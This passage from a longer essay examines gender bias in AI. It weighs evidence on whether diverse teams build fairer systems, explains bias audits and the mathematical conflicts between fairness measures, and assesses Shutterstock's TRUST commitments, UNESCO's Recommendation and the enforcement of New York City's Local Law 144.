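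Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, by engineers from ethnic minorities, or by engineers who scored low on a psychological test of unconscious associations between gender and careers. The result can't rule out a small difference, but it doesn't support the idea that code is fairer because a woman wrote it. VentureBeat misinterpreted the findings and had to correct its headline and article.

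The study does support mixed teams in another way. Two men's programs were more likely to make the same mistakes, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave better results than averaging those of two men. If each program has a typical error of σ, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (1 if they always err together, 0 if their errors are unrelated), the typical error of the average is:

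error of the average = σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

With invented numbers, suppose each program is typically wrong by 10 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, averaging their scores cuts the typical error to about 9.5 points. If it is 0.5, the error falls to about 8.7. Averaging can improve accuracy without improving fairness. If both programs score women 3 points too low, their average does too. The engineers worked alone, and the researchers combined their programs afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when men and women discuss a design together.

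Those discussions may matter most before anyone writes code. Cowgill and colleagues gave every engineer the same task, but a real team also decides what to build. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, studied that earlier stage with 27 pairs of software students. Each pair ranked 24 proposed features of a loan-approval system. Eight would make the system fairer, eight risked discrimination and eight were neutral. One risky feature applied extra scrutiny to applicants from poor neighbourhoods.

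The study compared pairs by sexual orientation, not gender. Pairs with at least one LGBTQ member firmly rejected an average of 5.23 of the eight risky features, while the other pairs rejected 4.29. But the LGBTQ-diverse pairs gave top priority to fewer of the fairness features, 1.69 against 2.21. Together, the two counts come to 6.92 out of a possible 16 for the LGBTQ-diverse pairs and 6.50 for the others, a small difference to support the title's claim that diversity "promotes" fairness. The researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was too small. They also chose to compare by sexual orientation only after the task, partly because it divided the pairs into groups of similar size. They plan to study gender next.

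Interviews with practitioners are more favourable to Sala. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026), de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhães interviewed 25 people on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees' accounts suggested that diverse colleagues helped teams to spot bias and question assumptions. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) lists a homogeneous team as a warning sign of bias, based on practitioners' accounts, though the practitioners stressed that diversity goes beyond demographics. Such accounts can show how a mixed team might help, but they do not measure the finished systems. De Souza Santos and Magalhães worked on both the interviews and the student experiment, so the findings are not fully independent.

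### Joy Buolamwini's mirror

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against harmful AI, agrees that teams should be diverse but says this is not enough. As a graduate student at MIT, she built the Aspire Mirror, which laid a digital mask over the user's reflection. Its face-tracking software did not reliably detect her dark-skinned face but did detect a white plastic mask she put on. "I was the black computer scientist who built the Aspire Mirror," she says in the Masters of Scale podcast transcript *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*.

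The fault came from software that Buolamwini had taken from elsewhere. She compares this to building a fence with ready-made parts from a shop instead of chopping the wood. Developers who reuse other people's code, data or models can also reuse their bias, whatever the developers' own gender or skin colour. She concludes that companies have to change their processes as well as their people.

Buolamwini's story also partly supports Sala. An earlier robot had failed to detect Buolamwini but had detected her fair-skinned roommate, so a developer who looked like the roommate might never have noticed the problem. Buolamwini's presence did not prevent the fault, but it helped to reveal it. Outsiders can also reveal faults. Buolamwini recalls that Kodak changed its film, which rendered dark tones poorly, after chocolate and furniture companies complained about pictures of their products.

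### Fair access to the work

The reasons to want more women in AI include better systems and fair access to the work and the power that comes with it. The typical American advertisement for an AI job lists pay of about $177,000 a year, compared with $80,000 for other jobs, according to WomenTech Network. People in senior AI jobs also influence what everyone else will use. Seo and Chung argue that men make most of the decisions about which tasks to automate. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, made a similar complaint at an AI summit in New Delhi. She told AFP, in an interview carried by CTV News, that half the population is "effectively not included in the conversations".

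This second reason would hold even if mixed and all-male teams built equally biased systems, because it is unfair to women if interviewers underrate them. It would be odd to require women to prove that hiring them will make a model fairer when employers do not ask this of men.

Sala often combines the two reasons. In the Shutterstock interview she said that her team's diversity "ensures our systems consider equitable outcomes", which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. Separating the reasons matters in practice because the evidence from Cowgill and colleagues suggests that a company that wants a less biased model should start with its data, while one that wants fair access should look at how it hires, promotes and keeps women.

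## Audits, fairness measures and accountability

Only measuring what a model does can show whether better data or a different team has made it less biased. Sala told AI for Good that Shutterstock audits its data for diversity and its models for bias "every time that we build an AI model", but she did not describe the method. When Shutterstock announced the TRUST commitments four months later, it gave no audit procedure, fairness measure or result either. It is unclear whether the company has published them elsewhere.

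### What the two audits would involve

A bias audit is a structured check of a dataset or model for differences between groups. To audit a photo library for gender, the auditors would first choose a target, such as an equal split or women's share of each occupation. They would then label the gender of the people pictured, using contributors' tags, human reviewers or software, and check a sample by hand to see how often the labels are wrong. Next they would count women and men in each subject, because a library with equal numbers overall can still show nearly all its surgeons as men. If a subject missed the target, the company could commission more pictures or give some existing ones more weight in training, then count again.

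An audit of a finished image generator would start from a list of requests that leave gender open, such as "a surgeon at work". The auditors would generate a few hundred pictures for each request, count the women and men, and compare the counts with the target. Comparing the counts with the training data would also show whether the model had amplified a skew. If the developers then changed the model, the auditors would need some new requests, since the developers could have tuned it to the old list.

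The number of pictures also matters. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2026 thesis, argues that auditors should weigh statistical evidence instead of just comparing one figure with a threshold. If a generator draws women half the time, about 96% of batches of 100 pictures will contain between 40 and 60 women. A count of 43 would therefore prove little, but 430 in 1,000 would be strong evidence of a skew.

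Sala told MIT Sloan Management Review that AI is part of almost everything customers do on Shutterstock's site, and that the company blocks attempts to generate unsafe content. A filter against nudity might wrongly block more harmless beach pictures of women than of men. Counting the women in the library would not reveal this, so auditors would have to compare the filter's errors for women and men, which they could do in more than one way.

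### A hiring model

Fairness measures can give conflicting results in hiring. In an invented example, 100 women and 100 men apply for jobs, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men are qualified. A model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 32 of 40 | 48 of 60 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 6 of 60 | 4 of 40 |
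| Total selected | 38 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 84% | 92% |

Whether this model is fair depends on the fairness measure, which is a formula that states what equal treatment would mean in a model's results. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines several, including these three:

- Statistical parity means that the model selects the same share of each group.
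- Error rate balance means that it wrongly rejects the same share of qualified people in each group, and wrongly selects the same share of unqualified people.
- Predictive parity means that the same share of the people it selects in each group are qualified.

The model satisfies only error rate balance. It fails statistical parity because its selection rate for women is 0.73 times its rate for men, and it fails predictive parity because its precision is 84% for one group and 92% for the other.

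Better engineering would not easily fix this. Chouldechova links the quantities in one equation, where p is the base rate (the share of a group that is qualified), PPV is the share of those selected who are qualified, FPR is the share of unqualified people whom the model wrongly selects, and FNR is the share of qualified people whom it wrongly rejects:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

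Suppose the developers adjust the model so that 90% of the people it selects in each group are qualified, and it still selects 80% of the qualified applicants. The equation then gives an FPR of 5.9% for women and 13.3% for men. The model now has predictive parity, but an unqualified man is more than twice as likely to be selected as an unqualified woman.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They wanted the scores to be calibrated, so that about 70% of women with a score of 0.7 are qualified, and likewise for men. They also wanted the average score to be the same for qualified women and qualified men, and the same for unqualified women and unqualified men.

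The hiring example shows why these conditions conflict. Call the average score of qualified people x and that of unqualified people y. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in each group must equal its base rate:

women: 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4

men: 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6

Unless the base rates are equal, all the conditions can hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means that the model predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that nearly meeting them all requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

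Both papers responded to a dispute about race. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The same mathematics applies to gender and to human decision-makers.

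Statistical parity conflicts even with perfect prediction. A perfect hiring model would select 40 women and 60 men, a ratio of 0.67, which is worse than the flawed model's 0.73. A lottery would score close to 1. But statistical parity has the advantage of not depending on anyone's judgement of who is qualified. Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre's study of mock interviews gives reason to doubt such judgements. If 50 of the women could do the job but interviewers failed ten of them, the employer's records would show 40 qualified women. An audit of error rates based on those records would count a model's rejection of the other ten as correct.

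An audit therefore requires someone to choose a measure and defend it. Sala does not do this in any statement found so far, and her stated aim of mitigating "bias and discrimination" is compatible with all three measures. Shutterstock can't simply copy an audit from hiring, because the people in generated pictures are not qualified or unqualified applicants. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits of language models' decisions concentrate on consequential settings such as hiring, while harms of representation also include stereotyping in everyday interactions. For everyday generated pictures, the main choice is the target to measure them against.

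### Whether equal statistics are enough

A model could pass an audit on any of these measures and still serve an unfair system. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects that the usual methods examine only a single decision. A college that judges every applicant by the same grades and test scores treats like cases alike, but it also passes on the effects of unequal schooling. In the hiring example, an auditor would take the base rates of 40% and 60% as given, though the gap might exist because unpaid care left women less time to train, or because earlier employers had denied them experience. A good audit result could even help to make the unfair system seem legitimate. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) likewise warns practitioners against treating statistical criteria as proof of justice.

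Green wants reformers to reduce both the inequalities that feed into a decision and the harm the decision does to people it goes against. Reducing the inequalities could also remove the mathematical conflict between the three measures. If 60 of the 100 women were qualified too, the same model would select 52 people from each group and satisfy all three. Sala's short courses for women address these inequalities, so in this respect her remedies go further than an audit.

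The best reply is *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019), by Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, including Kleinberg and Raghavan, who had helped to prove that fairness conditions conflict. It argues that computing can diagnose injustice, though it cannot cure it by itself. After Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis systems performed worse on women and darker-skinned people, Microsoft and IBM reported improvements. Building a model also forces people to be explicit about what they want. An employer can say that it wants "the most qualified applicant" without explaining what that means, but a developer has to define the phrase, and others can then challenge the definition.

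Abebe and colleagues also warn that people may start to aim for the measure itself. Their example is the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as strong evidence of discriminatory impact. Some employers enforce the rule strictly and neglect other kinds of bias. In the hiring example, the employer could raise the ratio from 0.73 to 0.81 by selecting four women at random from the 62 the model rejected. Only eight of the 62 are qualified, so this would probably add no more than one qualified woman. The reply to Green is convincing only where somebody acts on the diagnosis and does more than improve the score.

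### Voluntary commitments

Sala often presents accountability as putting agreed principles into practice. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that in 2021 she was the only industry representative at UNESCO to support its Recommendation on the ethics of AI, and that Shutterstock then translated those principles into TRUST.

TRUST stands for training, royalties, uplift, safeguards and transparency. Shutterstock promises to train on licensed data, pay artists, promote representation "that reflects the world", control harmful content and label AI-generated pictures. Gender comes under uplift, where the company says its teams strive to improve the representation of different genders, ethnicities and orientations. Shutterstock sets no figure or deadline for this, and its transparency commitment covers the origin of pictures but not the publication of audits. The company itself judges whether it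 has kept these promises. Customers and artists may be able to enforce contract terms such as legal protection or royalties, but the promise on representation does not appear to give anyone a similar claim.

UNESCO's Recommendation has wider backing, since its 193 member states agreed on the text in November 2021, but it is no more binding. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) describes it as voluntary. Sala spoke at the Recommendation's presentation in Paris, where she called it "a symbol of societal progress" and said that leadership on AI ethics should include women's often "excluded voices".

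Under the gender chapter of UNESCO's Recommendation, governments should reserve public money for gender programmes, include a gender action plan in their digital policies and keep stereotypes out of AI systems. Under another chapter, they should promote development teams and training data that reflect their populations, which is a clearer target than Sala has given. The Recommendation also says that responsibility must always lie with people or legal entities such as companies, never with an AI system. Governments can turn any of this into national law, but UNESCO cannot penalise those that don't.

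UNESCO launched two tools in December 2022 to help countries apply the Recommendation. Governments use the Readiness Assessment Methodology to examine how well prepared their countries are. The Ethical Impact Assessment covers a particular AI system and, under the Recommendation, should include a gender perspective. India's IT ministry and UNESCO released a readiness report at a summit in New Delhi in 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*. Neither tool lets UNESCO force a government or company to change anything. A public body could give the impact assessment more force by requiring one before it buys a system.

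Progress on the Recommendation's gender chapter has been slow. Women4Ethical AI, the platform Sala co-chairs, presented a study of AI and gender at a conference in Paris in October 2024. The study found that, three years after agreeing to the Recommendation, most countries had not addressed gender equality in their AI policies, and that those that had were often "only scratching the surface", as GCED Clearinghouse's *Women4Ethical AI Conference* reports. The 58-page study, which UNESCO (2024) published, covers healthcare, work, stereotypes in generative AI, surveillance and gender-based violence. It makes nine recommendations for progress, including on the gender chapter, according to IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich whose director, Caitlin Corrigan, worked on the study. The recommendations are for governments and others, and the platform cannot enforce them.

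Sala's wish for governance like aviation's suggests stronger oversight. Aviation regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers, require reports of serious incidents and can ground an aircraft model that proves unsafe. The equivalent for gender bias would be an outside body that could test AI systems before release, investigate complaints and withdraw systems from use. Sala did not go into this detail. Bias is also harder to notice than a plane crash. A woman whom the hiring model rejects cannot see that it selected 52% of the men and 38% of the women, so someone has to collect and publish those figures.

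### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits some employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began to enforce the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

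The audit must be independent and report an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group. For a tool that selects people, this is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, which gives 0.73 for women in the hiring example. For a tool that scores people, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The impact ratio is a version of statistical parity, and the law does not require auditors to report error rates. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the law also sets no pass mark. An employer could publish the ratio of 0.73 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact" audit instead of "bias audit" because the law covers only one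 kind of bias, by race and gender.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 116 by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. This difference does not prove that the rest broke the law, because not all such software falls under it and employers have wide latitude to decide whether their own tools do.

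The published figures can also mislead because many applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose an employer selects 42 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. Another 40 applicants give no gender, and the employer selects ten of them. If 20 of the 40 are women and all ten of those selected are men, the true rates are 35% and 50%, and the ratio falls to 0.70. This is an extreme invented case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule. Even so, outsiders had 116 audits to criticise because of the law, while TRUST includes no promise to publish any.

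In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement "ineffective" after reviewing the two years to June 2025. DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they checked the same companies. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached DCWP. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still citing the review in August 2026 as evidence of significant gaps in enforcement.

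DCWP may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency has more money and staff, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. His early priorities include pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making. It is not yet clear whether these changes have led to penalties under Local Law 144.

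Illinois has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, whereas Local Law 144 only requires employers to measure and disclose differences. The EU's AI Act will impose duties on high-risk systems, including many hiring tools, but an amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
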